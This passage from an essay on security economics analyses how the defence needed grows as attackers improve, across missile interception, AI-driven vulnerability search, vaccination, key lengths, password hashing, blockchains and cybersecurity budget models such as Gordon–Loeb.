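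This saving depends on the attacker's inaccuracy. If Iran had aimed every missile well, the defenders would have needed about twice as many interceptors against the same number of missiles. If the same share of missiles always fell on empty ground, the saving would reduce the number of interceptors needed without changing ε.

Companies rank targets too. A shop can guard its jewellery more closely than its socks and accept some theft of socks. This works when the losses are separate, but it can fail badly when one target gives access to another. An office printer may hold nothing worth stealing and still give an intruder a way into the payroll system. If the company divides its network so that an intruder can't get beyond the printer, it can leave the printer less protected.

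### The cost of running AI everywhere

Computer defenders have traditionally been able to protect more machines cheaply, because once someone has written an antivirus program, running it on another million laptops costs very little. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, argues that advanced AI could remove this advantage. The price of any given level of capability has fallen rapidly, but developers have kept launching their best models at tens of dollars per million output tokens, and these models do better the longer they run. The cost of the best protection could therefore rise with the size of the attack surface, while attackers could still afford to run the same models against a few selected points.

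Suppose a company has 10,000 different programs and devices, and thoroughly searching one for flaws takes $1,000 of inference compute. The company needs $10 million to search them all, while an attacker can search ten of them for $10,000. If better models make it worth spending ten times as much on each, the attacker's cost rises to $100,000 and the company's to $100 million. Both costs rise tenfold, so ε is 1, but few companies could find the extra $90 million. Even if the company searches 90 per cent of its systems, an attacker who picks ten at random has a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one that is unsearched.

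The argument holds only if extra searching keeps finding flaws. Withers expects it to, because complex software contains an effectively unlimited number of them. If searching stopped being useful after the first $1,000 per system, the defender would never need to spend more than $10 million, however rich the attacker became.

Withers judges that AI currently tends to help defenders on balance, because it can respond at the speed of an automated attack and watch an entire network at once. Defenders can also pool data and tools, which is harder for criminals who work in secret. Anthropic's search of open-source software in 2026 gives some further reason for optimism, because it was limited by people's time, not the cost of running the model. But Anthropic runs its own models, and an ordinary company would have to pay the market price for the same search.

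Defenders benefit most when many systems run the same software. If the 10,000 systems are laptops running the same program, its maker can search the code for flaws once and send every laptop the same patch. A $10 million search of a program on 100 million computers costs ten cents per computer. The cost of finding flaws depends on the number of different programs, which is usually far smaller than the number of machines. But attackers also benefit from shared software, because one unpatched flaw can be used against every copy.

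### Organisations that cannot keep up

A patch protects a computer only once someone installs it. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organisations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to change. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

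The 2017 WannaCry attack infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused over $4 billion in losses. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. That year, the American credit reporting agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used for its websites. Its staff finished patching within days but missed one old web application. Two months later, attackers got in through that application and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Years before, an audit had recommended automatic patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not acted on it. More protection for the systems it had already patched would not have protected the one it missed.

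A low ε does not help a company that leaves its defences unchanged. Murphy and Stone argue that many such companies have been safe mainly because skilled criminals are scarce and have better targets. AI could let each criminal attack more companies, allow less skilled people to join in, and make attackers harder to trace.

Cheaper attacks would then increase the number of targets. Suppose that for every company with $10 million worth stealing, there are ten with $1 million and a hundred with $100,000. Each time the cost of an attack falls tenfold, about ten times as many companies become worth attacking. If each needs a similar amount of protection, the country's total bill rises tenfold, even if attacks on the original targets don't intensify. The distribution is invented, but it shows how ε could be 1 higher for a whole economy than for any single company in it.

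Many small companies use Apple phones or rent computers from Google, so they benefit from those firms' security spending and do not have to build all their own defences. Murphy and Stone reply that most small companies also run enough of their own software to need separate investment. A small company could reduce that need by moving more of its work to a large provider, but it would then share any flaw in the provider's systems with all the provider's other customers.

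### Protection shared by a whole population

Public health has shared defences too, and their cost depends mainly on how many people they protect. Suppose each person infected with a disease would pass it to R others if nobody were immune. If a vaccine completely blocks infection and people mix evenly, vaccinating a share 1 − 1/R of the population is enough to prevent an epidemic.

| R | Share to vaccinate | Doses for 100 million people, one each |
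|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50 million |
| 5 | 80% | 80 million |
| 10 | 90% | 90 million |
| 20 | 95% | 95 million |

An attacker who made a disease ten times as contagious, raising R from 2 to 20, would less than double the number of doses needed. With respect to R, ε is 1/(R − 1), which falls from 1 to about 0.05 over that range. Releasing the disease in a hundred cities instead of one would not change the threshold. The release would still cause harm, because vaccinating to the threshold prevents an epidemic but not every infection. If vaccination cuts the number of people each case infects to 0.5, each person infected in the release leads to about one further case on average, so total cases still grow in proportion to the size of the release.

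Vaccines usually protect against one disease or a few related ones. An attacker with ten unrelated diseases might force the defender to develop ten vaccines, which makes ε about 1 with respect to the number of diseases. An attacker could also alter a disease so that an existing vaccine stopped working, much as Russia's jet drones escaped interceptors designed for slower drones.

Cleaner air avoids much of this problem. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light can remove or disable many kinds of airborne germ, including ones that nobody has identified. If equipping and running buildings this way cost $100 a year per person, a country of 100 million would pay $10 billion a year whether it faced one airborne disease or fifty. A more contagious disease would still require more air cleaning. If the risk of infection is proportional to the concentration of germs in a room, stopping an epidemic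 with clean air alone requires removing germs R times as fast as ordinary ventilation does. Cleaning the air also does little against diseases that spread through food or touch.

Shared protection can also fail in places where coverage is low. If a disease has an R of 10, a country meets the threshold when 90 per cent of its people are immune. But if only half the people in one town are immune, each case there could at first infect about five others in the town, and the town would still have an epidemic.

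## Cryptography, passwords and proof of work

Cryptographers can often calculate how much work an attack would take, because they choose the mathematical problem that the attacker has to solve. Depending on the problem, ε can be close to 0, 1/2 or 1.

### Longer keys

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret key, which is a string of ones and zeros (bits). Against a well-designed cipher, an attacker can do little better than try one key after another, a method known as brute force. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys and therefore the length of the search. If the attacker can try A keys, and the defender tolerates a chance L that one of them is right, the key needs

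k = log₂(A/L)

bits. A millionfold rise in the attacker's computing power therefore requires only 20 more bits. This is the same logarithmic growth as with independent layers of defence. For a key of 128 bits, a common length, ε is about 0.011.

Longer keys also require little extra computation. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a blog by a cryptographer, explains that AES, the most widely used cipher of this type, repeats its scrambling step 10, 12 or 14 times, depending on key length. Moving from the shortest key (128 bits) to the longest (256 bits) adds about 40 per cent to the work of encryption but multiplies the work of a brute-force search by about 3 × 10^38. The economist Eric Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, estimates that a trillion copies of Amazon's cloud-computing business, running for the age of the universe, could make about 10^45 of the 10^77 guesses in a 256-bit search.

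Suppose computing power became 13 times cheaper every year, the rate Roodman and Bye found for AI of a given quality. Defenders would need 3.7 more key bits a year, so moving from 128 to 256 bits would last them about 35 years. They would have to add the bits early, because a spy can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it later. A message that must stay secret for ten years would need 37 more bits than one that matters only today.

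### Merkle puzzles

This kind of cipher is useful only to people who already share a key. In 1974 Ralph Merkle proposed a way for two strangers to agree on a key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send. In a later version of the scheme, Alice sends Bob a million puzzles, each of which contains a different secret and takes about a million steps to solve. Bob picks one at random, solves it, and tells Alice which secret he found without revealing it. Alice and Bob each do about a million steps. The eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle Bob picked, so may have to solve nearly all of them, which takes about a trillion steps.

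If the honest parties do n steps of work, the attacker needs about n² steps. Required defence therefore grows with the square root of the attacker's computing power, so ε is one half.

Merkle's scheme can be built from a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking output that is very hard to reverse. Barak and Mahmoody (2008), in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal*, proved that no scheme that relies only on such a function can do better than the square, apart from a constant factor. They model the hash function as a perfectly random one that everybody can query. Alice and Bob can share a secret only through queries that both of them made, and an eavesdropper can find those with about n² queries of her own. The best earlier result, by Impagliazzo and Rudich, gave an attack that needed about n^6 queries, which left open the possibility of an ε as low as one sixth. A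 scheme that took a billion steps to run might then have taken 10^54 to break. The new proof lowers that to roughly 10^18, and the computers that maintain the currency Bitcoin perform about 200 times as many hash calculations every second. (The proof counts only queries. For some schemes, working out which queries to make could take the eavesdropper much longer.)

Merkle argued that such schemes would become more useful as computers improved. If everyone's computers became a thousand times faster and Alice and Bob used all the extra speed, the attack would take a million times as many steps, which would take a thousand times as long even on the attacker's faster computer. But they would also have to send a thousand times as many puzzles. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) says the scheme is probably impractical for this reason.

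Barak and Mahmoody note that a quantum search method would let an eavesdropper break Merkle's scheme in about n steps, which raises ε to 1. Researchers have since designed a scheme that runs on ordinary computers and forces a quantum attacker to take nearly n^1.5 steps, giving an ε of about two thirds.

Today's internet instead uses methods that are believed to take an attacker far more than n² steps to break. These methods rely on problems with a special algebraic structure, and that structure might also help an attacker.

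### Slow password checks

A careful website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. When somebody logs in, the website hashes the password they typed and compares the two hashes. A thief who steals the stored hashes has to guess passwords and hash every guess. The website can slow the thief down by choosing a slow hash function, but this also slows each login.

Suppose a site has a million logins a day and each password hash takes a tenth of a second, for a daily total of about 28 hours of processor time. If thieves acquire a hundred times as much computing power, the site can hold them to the same number of guesses only by making the hash a hundred times slower. Its users would then wait ten seconds to log in, and the site would need about 2,800 hours of processor time a day. The site's computation must grow in proportion to the thieves' computing power, so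 ε is exactly 1.

| Attacker's computing power rises | Key that began at 128 bits | Honest parties' work with Merkle puzzles | Cost of each login with slow hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 135 bits | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 1 million-fold | 148 bits | 1,000-fold | 1 million-fold |
| 1 trillion-fold | 168 bits | 1 million-fold | 1 trillion-fold |

Slow hashing is still worthwhile, because the site computes one hash per login and the thief may need billions of them. Because ε is 1, it also keeps pace with general progress in computers at no extra cost, as long as the site's processors improve as fast as the thief's. Its protection weakens if only the thief's hardware improves. Budish assumes that specialised chips compute one common hash function at least 10,000 times as cheaply as ordinary computers. Designers of password hashes therefore prefer functions that need a lot of memory,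 which gives such chips less of an advantage.

Users can protect themselves much more easily by choosing longer passwords. Each random letter or digit they add multiplies the number of possible passwords by 62, so four more characters offset a millionfold rise in the thief's computing power. But people rarely choose passwords at random.

### Charging for every attempt

A website can also require proof of work, meaning that visitors must solve a computational puzzle before it responds. *Security Without Detection* (Singh, Roy and Pushkala, 2025) describes a system that asks each visitor for a value that, when hashed together with a fresh challenge, gives an output starting with a set number of zero bits. Visitors can find such a value only by trial and error, so each additional zero bit doubles the expected work. The website checks the answer with a single hash, however many zero bits it requires.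 Ten more zero bits are therefore enough to deter an attack worth a thousand times as much, without adding to the website's work per check.

Honest visitors, however, also have to do a thousand times as much work. At the price per hash that Singh and colleagues assume, solving 10,000 puzzles with 20 zeros each would cost an attacker about 50 cents, which would hardly discourage a serious criminal. With 34 zeros, each attempt and each honest visit would cost about 80 cents. ε is zero for the website but 1 for its visitors. Singh and colleagues reduce this burden by giving easier puzzles to visitors with a good reputation and none to those with a trusted certificate. That works only if the website can tell honest visitors from attackers, which proof of work was supposed to make unnecessary.

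### The cost of securing a blockchain

Bitcoin uses proof of work to maintain a shared record of payments, called a blockchain, without a bank or government in charge. Miners compete to solve hash puzzles, and about every ten minutes the winner adds a block of payments to the record and collects a reward. Anyone who controls most of the miners' computing power can rewrite recent blocks, and so could pay for something, receive it, erase the payment and spend the same coins again.

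Budish shows in three steps how much it costs to prevent this. First, anyone may become a miner, so people join until the total cost of mining a block equals the reward, P. Next, an attacker must briefly outspend all the honest miners. In Budish's main example, sellers wait an hour before they hand over what they sold, and the cheapest attack costs as much as mining 20 ordinary blocks. An attack worth V is therefore unprofitable only if 20 × P exceeds V. It follows that

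P > V/20

so for every block, miners must receive at least 5 per cent of what an attacker could steal. A richer prize makes attackers willing to buy more computing power, and the payments to miners must rise in proportion, so ε is 1 with respect to the value of an attack.

| Value of an attack | Security cost per year | Security cost per transaction |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2.6 billion | $25 |
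| $1 billion | $2.6 trillion | $25,000 |
| $100 billion | $263 trillion | $2.5 million |

Preventing a $40 billion attack would cost as much as the world's economic output for 2023. These figures may be too low, since a successful attacker also collects the mining rewards. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, those rewards would cover the entire cost of the attack.

Banks, by contrast, rely on their own guards, the police and the threat of prison. One police force can protect many banks as long as criminals don't rob them all at once, and courts deter many crimes without holding a trial. Budish calls these economies of scale, because society pays a largely fixed cost to protect a large volume of business. As a generous upper limit on that cost, Budish adds all American spending on police, prisons and courts to the output of the financial industry, for a total of about $1 trillion a year.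 American finance handles at least $1 quadrillion of transactions a year, so trust costs at most 0.1 per cent of that volume. This is strong evidence that conventional finance is cheap to protect now, but it doesn't show how the cost would change if criminals became more capable or harder to catch.

### Replies to Budish

Bitcoin miners have earned about $250,000 per block in recent years. By Budish's main formula, this would deter only attacks worth less than $5 million. Even so, nobody has carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin, though attackers have succeeded against smaller currencies such as Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic.

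Budish's own explanation is that Bitcoin miners use specialised chips that are useless for anything else, so an attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would make the attacker's chips worthless. Counting that loss makes security about 2,500 times cheaper, so protection against a $100 billion attack would cost just over $100 billion a year. But the required payment is still a fixed fraction of V, so ε is still 1. Relying on a collapse also invites sabotage by people who have bet on a fall in the price.

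A blockchain can instead require participants to deposit coins, which it confiscates if they cheat. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, adopted this approach in 2022. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024), Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden find that this approach can work if the network is reliable and the attacker holds less than two thirds of the deposits. An attacker with a larger share can withdraw its coins before the system confiscates them.

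Others have replied that Bitcoin's users would agree to ignore a fraudulent record, or that victims could assemble a majority of their own and restore the old one. Budish accepts that either response could make attacks harder. But users who settle disputes by agreement are the kind of trusted authority Bitcoin was meant to avoid, and retaliation requires every large user to be ready to outspend the other miners at any time.

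Some changes reduce the cost without changing its growth. Fitting a thousand times as many transactions into each block would cut the cost per transaction from $25,000 to $25 in the $1 billion example, as long as the extra transactions didn't give attackers more to steal. It would also help if sellers waited longer before releasing goods, because an attacker would have to outspend the miners for longer. Miners might also earn money by doing useful computing, such as running AI models, but *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) finds that the cost of an attack would remain proportional to the reward.

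*The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (2020) estimates that mining cost about 0.3 per cent of the value of transactions, and concludes that this was not too high. That is reasonable as a judgement of the level, but if mining costs stay at 0.3 per cent of a growing volume, they grow in proportion to it, as Budish predicts.

### When a discovery changes the formula

All these calculations assume that attackers use the best method known today. In July 2026, an AI model's discovery changed the calculation for HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message). Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, with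 occasional guidance from a non-specialist researcher, found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key size. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The Hacker News (2026) gives the estimated number of operations needed to break each version of HAWK.

| Version | Before | After | Equivalent rise in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a test version) | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million-fold |
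| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4 trillion-fold |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | about 10^32-fold |

The exponents fell by 28 to 41 per cent, somewhat less than "half". Because the discovery reduced the exponent, it sped up attacks on long keys far more than attacks on short ones. By contrast, Anthropic's other result that day made an attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster, which eight to ten more bits would offset.

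HAWK's two full-strength versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, so by that measure the required defence only doubled. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and its designers withdrew it the next day because the larger version could not compete. No working system depended on HAWK, so the withdrawal did not disrupt users.

AI may only have brought the discovery forward. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of the method's designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and reports that a human reached similar results later the same week. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering, the attack used well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, and AI will probably be good at such work. The blog expresses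 more concern about methods that let strangers communicate securely than about ciphers such as AES, because those methods depend on a handful of mathematical problems that relatively few people have studied.

A worse discovery could make the required key length grow faster than logarithmically with the attacker's computing power. If the attacker's work grew with the cube of the key's length, ε would be one third, and a millionfold rise in computing power would require keys a hundred times as long. Some schemes fail even more completely. Anthropic notes that researchers broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, in an hour on a laptop.

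In late 2026 AI also found weaknesses in cryptographic methods already in use. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two NIST standards, though the attacks would still need an impossible number of operations. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, reports that the New York Times identified the affected method as elliptic curve cryptography, which secures web browsing, messages and banking apps. The repair may be fairly easy if longer keys are enough. Otherwise, many organisations will have to replace the method, and messages that spies have already recorded will stay exposed.

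### Ways around the cipher

Attackers often do not need to break the mathematics of encryption, because they can exploit mistakes in the code that implements it, and a longer key does not fix those mistakes. Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use for encryption. Anthropic says these came from programmers' errors in implementing the algorithms.

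Suppose that guessing a company's key would cost a trillion dollars, while tricking an employee into revealing it would cost $10,000. The company's security then depends on how hard its employees are to fool. If AI reduces the cost of the trick to $100, a longer key won't help, and the company has to spend more on training, or on a system in which no single employee can reveal the key. The same is true of blockchains. Budish lists both majority attacks and thefts from firms that hold cryptocurrency, and a thief who can steal coins from such a firm doesn't have to outspend the miners.

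## How much a defender should rationally spend

Few organisations outside cryptography can calculate how much defence they need, and changes in their security budgets are an unreliable substitute for that calculation. A rational firm budgets for its optimal spending, which can grow much more slowly than required defence and can even fall as attackers improve.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out the model on which most later work builds. A firm holds some valuable information, such as a list of customers. If it adds nothing to its existing security, an attack succeeds with probability v, the information's vulnerability. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack, so the firm expects to lose vL. Spending a further z dollars lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v), which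 is called the breach function. The firm's total expected cost is

S(z, v) × L + z

The defender's total cost, which is security spending plus expected loss, is lowest when the last dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. That condition determines the budget but does not limit the remaining risk.

Gordon and Loeb work through two kinds of breach function. One is a power function, S = v/(1 + az)^b, where a and b measure how much protection a dollar buys. If b is 1, the optimal spending is

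z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

and the expected loss that remains is √(vL/a). Both grow with the square root of vL once the amounts are large.

Suppose the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach (a = 1/$100,000), and the firm initially expects to lose $400,000 a year if it spends nothing. If attacks become more frequent, L rises in proportion.

| Attacks rise | Expected loss with no spending | Optimal spending | Expected loss that remains | Spending that keeps the remaining loss at $200,000 |
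|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $400,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 4-fold | $1.6m | $300,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| 16-fold | $6.4m | $700,000 | $800,000 | $3.1m |
| 100-fold | $40m | $1.9m | $2m | $19.9m |

When attacks rise a hundredfold, the firm spends 19 times as much on defence. This understates the increase needed to keep the firm as safe as it was, which is 199 times. The firm lets its expected loss rise tenfold because preventing the extra losses would cost more than the losses themselves.

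For other values of b, optimal spending eventually grows as the number of attacks to the power 1/(b + 1), while required defence grows as the number of attacks to the power 1/b. In the long run, optimal spending therefore always grows more slowly than the number of attacks, even when required defence does not. If b were 0.5, which is below the range Gordon and Loeb consider, required defence would grow with the square of the number of attacks, and optimal spending only with its two-thirds power.

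Their other breach function is the exponential S = v^(1 + az). The optimal budget leaves an expected loss of 1/(a × ln(1/v)), which does not depend on L. If v is 50 per cent and a is again 1/$100,000, each $100,000 spent halves the remaining chance of a breach. A firm that finds it worth spending anything holds its expected loss at about $144,000 however frequent attacks become, and each doubling of attacks adds $100,000 to its budget. Optimal spending and required defence therefore grow together, both logarithmically. The budget is a good guide to required defence only because each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage, as independent layers of equal price would.

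### Why better attackers can mean smaller budgets

More skilful attackers raise v rather than L, which can reduce the optimal budget. With the exponential function above, spending $100,000 squares the chance that an attack succeeds. That cuts a 50 per cent chance to 25 per cent, but it cuts a 99 per cent chance only to 98 per cent. If L is $400,000, the spending prevents $100,000 of expected losses in the first case and about $4,000 in the second.

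With these numbers, Gordon and Loeb find that the firm should spend nothing if v is below about 10 per cent or above about 70 per cent. Optimal spending peaks at around $47,000 when v is near 50 per cent, which leaves a 36 per cent chance that an attack succeeds. If better attackers raise v to 90 per cent, the optimal budget falls to zero, although keeping the chance of a successful attack at 36 per cent would cost about $870,000. They give the example of a firm trying to sell a business unit. So many people may know about the plan that stopping every leak would cost more than the secret is worth.

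Under the ratio form of the contest success function, the firm's optimal defence spending also rises and then falls as the attacker's effort grows. Suppose a firm could lose $1 million, and an attacker who puts in effort A against defence D succeeds with probability A/(A + D). The firm minimises its total cost by spending D = √($1m × A) − A.

| Attack effort | Optimal spending | Attacker's chance of success | Spending that keeps the chance at 10% |
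|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $90,000 | 10% | $90,000 |
| $40,000 | $160,000 | 20% | $360,000 |
| $250,000 | $250,000 | 50% | $2.25m |
| $640,000 | $160,000 | 80% | $5.76m |
| $1m | $0 | 100% | $9m |

As attack effort grows, the required defence stays at nine times that effort, but the firm's optimal spending peaks at a quarter of the amount at stake and then falls to zero.

Budgets don't have to fall this way. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) proves that optimal spending never falls as vulnerability rises if an extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach at least as much in a more vulnerable system as in a less vulnerable one. The power function meets this condition and the exponential one does not. Which function better describes real security spending is an empirical question.

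### The 37 per cent bound

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both of their breach functions, a firm should never spend more than 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the loss it would expect without the extra security. For the power function with b equal to 1, the maximum is 25 per cent.

Lelarge shows that the 37 per cent bound also holds whenever each extra dollar cuts the remaining chance of a breach by no larger a percentage than the dollar before. That condition is plausible if a firm can choose among many independent protections, since it will buy the best value first. The bound can fail when a limited budget would remove a threat almost completely, because the last dollars then cut the remaining risk by a very large percentage. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives examples of this kind that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions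 and justify spending up to 50 per cent of the expected loss. Relaxing one smoothness condition raises that limit to almost 100 per cent. A large fixed cost, such as setting up a monitoring centre, can also push the optimum above 37 per cent.

Even where the bound holds, it limits spending only as a share of the expected loss. If attacks multiply that loss by a hundred, the bound rises by the same factor, so it doesn't determine ε. The bound also assumes that the firm cares only about average costs and would treat a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million like a certain loss of $1 million. Gordon and Loeb therefore exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, for which the public may want a fixed level of safety at almost any price.

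Budgets are even harder to interpret over short periods. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) takes into account that attacks tend to come in bursts and that protection becomes obsolete. In this model, a firm does best to raise its spending after an attack, because more attacks will probably follow soon. A rise in the budget may therefore reflect a temporary danger. Part of every budget also replaces old protection. A firm with $1 million worth of protection, a fifth of which becomes obsolete each year, must spend $200,000 a year just to maintain it.

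### Spending when the firm's own AI improves

The square-root rule reappears in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, whose model concerns firms that give AI systems access to their data and operations. For each unit of AI it deploys, a firm spends d on security, and the chance of a breach is 1/(1 + d). A breach costs λθ, where λ is the size of the loss and θ is the capability of the firm's AI. The firm therefore minimises

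λθ/(1 + d) + d

and its best choice is d = √(λθ) − 1, provided λθ is above 1. This is the power function with b equal to 1 again, in different units.

If θ rises fourfold, √(λθ) doubles, and so does the expected loss the firm accepts. For example, when λθ rises from 4 to 16, optimal spending rises from 1 to 3 and the expected loss from 2 to 4. Keeping the expected loss at 2 would have required spending of 7. For large λθ, the defence required to hold the expected loss constant grows in proportion to θ, while optimal spending grows in proportion to the square root of θ.

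The chance of a breach, by contrast, falls from a half to a quarter. The paper states that more capable systems need more defence to hold this chance constant, but its formula for the chance does not contain θ, so a firm could keep it at a half by leaving its spending at 1. The same rise in capability therefore implies an ε of zero if the firm wants a fixed chance of a breach, and about 1 if it wants a fixed expected loss. Optimal spending gives an ε between these two values.

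Since θ measures the capability of the firm's own AI, the model does not show how budgets respond to better attackers. It also assumes that firms give more capable AI more access and authority, so a breach does more damage. If a firm limited its AI's access enough to keep the damage the same, better AI would not raise its security spending per unit.

Firms can also respond by using less AI. In an example based on the high cost of breaches in healthcare, the optimal level of deployment falls by a third as θ rises from 0.5 to 2, and recovers only when θ is well above 2. Between θ = 1 and θ = 2, optimal security spending per unit of AI rises 2.4-fold, but the total security budget only about doubles because the firm has less AI to protect.

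### Putting attackers off

In the models so far, attackers do not react to the defender's spending. Real criminals may give up on a well-defended target, which gives the defender another reason to spend. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adapts a Cold War model of weapons deployment. The defender moves first, and the attacker then makes as many attempts as are worth their cost. Each attempt succeeds independently with probability s. If a breach is worth G to the attacker and each attempt costs c, attacking stops being worthwhile once s falls to about c/G. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach that point the "Price of Deterrence".

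Depending on the case, the defender does best to pay this price and deter attacks, to spend less and accept some attacks, or to spend nothing. In one of their examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and earns the attacker the same amount, each attempt costs the attacker $10,000, and the breach function is exponential. Deterrence is best until v reaches about 80 per cent. At that point it costs about $94,000, whereas the optimal spending against a single attack in the Gordon–Loeb model is about $26,000. If v is any higher, the defender should spend nothing.

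Cheaper attacks have a similar effect. If v is 50 per cent in this example, deterrence costs $24,000. That cost grows only logarithmically, by about $33,000 each time attempts become ten times cheaper. When an attempt costs $100, the defender should still pay $90,000 to deter it. When an attempt costs $10, deterrence would cost $123,000, which is more than the defender could lose, so the optimal budget drops to zero.

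Ebel and Mitra conclude that the Gordon–Loeb model generally recommends too little spending. Their conclusion depends on attackers making many independent attempts, since an attacker who kept repeating the same technique would be cheaper to deter. It also depends on attackers knowing how well defended the target is and seeking a profit. A government's spies may have other goals and keep trying long after a criminal would have stopped.

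### A race to find the flaw

Majumdar and Chavan, whose results on repairing every weakness appeared earlier, also model deterrence as a race between defender and attacker to find the same flaw. The attacker gets nothing if the defender finds it first, but otherwise earns V per day until the defender notices and repairs the damage.

Let m be the defender's discovery rate, μ its repair rate after a break-in, r the attacker's search speed per unit of effort, and c the cost of that effort. A small amount of effort has a chance of about r/m of winning the race, and a win earns V/μ on average. The attacker therefore stays away if

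m × μ ≥ Vr/c

If attackers search four times as fast at the same cost, the product of the two rates must quadruple. A defender that can only improve discovery needs four times the discovery rate, so ε is 1. A defender that can improve both rates can double each, which roughly doubles the cost, so ε is about 0.5. Its ε is lower because it has two ways to make an attack less profitable.

Deterrence may still not be worth paying for. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments, which uses arbitrary units for rates and costs, attacks become cheaper while the repair rate stays fixed.

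| Cost of attack effort | Discovery rate needed for deterrence | Optimal discovery rate | Chance of a break-in at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 16 | 2.8 | 58% |
| 0.125 | 32 | 1.4 | 79% |

Until the cost of attack effort falls to 0.6, the defender buys exactly as much discovery as deterrence requires. Below 0.6, each halving of that cost doubles the discovery rate needed for deterrence and halves the rate that is optimal for the defender.

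A defender that can also pay for faster repair does better. At the lowest attack cost in the table, it should put all its extra money into repair. This cuts the expected time that attackers have access from 0.79 to 0.30, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. Judged only by its spending on prevention, this defender would seem to have stopped responding to the threat.

Repair is valuable in the model because attackers are assumed to earn money only while they have access. That assumption fits criminals who rent out hijacked computers, but a thief who copies a customer database in an hour loses little if the firm repairs the flaw the next day. Defenders in the model can also buy any discovery or repair rate at a constant price, but the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws in 2026 suggests that repair, at least, can be hard to speed up.

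### Attacks on the defences themselves

Attackers can also respond by learning to defeat the defences they meet. *The Adversarial Discount* models an attacker whose investment in AI makes attacks more potent and the defender's existing AI less effective. Suppose one more unit of attacker investment makes every defence 5 per cent less effective. A firm with 10 units of defence loses the equivalent of half a unit, and a firm with 100 units loses five. The paper calls this extra return to the attacker the "erosion premium". It is proportional to the amount of defence, so a firm that invests more also gives attackers more reason to study its defences.

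Erosion can add as much as 1 to ε. To keep the chance of a breach constant, defence must grow roughly in proportion to attack potency divided by the effectiveness of each unit of defence. If potency grows with the square root of the attacker's investment and defences stay equally effective, ε is about 0.5. If effectiveness also falls in inverse proportion to that investment, ε is about 1.5.

A rational defender would accept some of the added risk rather than pay to prevent all of it. In the model, the chance of a breach at the optimal budget grows as the square root of the ratio of potency to effectiveness. If potency doubles and effectiveness halves, keeping the chance of a breach constant takes roughly four times as much defence, but the defender's best choice is to let that chance double.

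The attacker's best response may also make the data misleading. At moderate rates of erosion, attackers first invest more as defence grows, because they have more to gain by undermining it, and then invest less once defence is strong enough. Ebel and Mitra find the same rise and fall in the number of attempts. Data from moderately defended firms could therefore show attacks increasing with security spending even though the spending makes those firms safer.

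The erosion premium rests on an assumption about how defences fail, and the paper does not measure how quickly they do. The premium is probably large for a filter that recognises known attacks, since an attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it gets through. It should be close to zero for a longer encryption key. Defenders can limit erosion by using AI to attack their own systems and fixing the weaknesses they find. The paper argues that they can't eliminate it, because they must test every change for safety and compatibility while attackers can adapt immediately.

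### Losses that fall on other people

All of these budgets are optimal for the defender alone. A break-in at a hospital or a software company also harms patients or customers, who may never receive compensation. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* includes such losses by multiplying λ by 1 + e, where e is outsiders' loss as a share of the firm's own. If outsiders lose as much as the firm and λθ is 4, the firm would spend 1 per unit of AI, but spending 1.83 would be best for society. Lelarge similarly concludes that users of computer networks buy too little protection, because each user's protection also makes infection less likely for everyone else.

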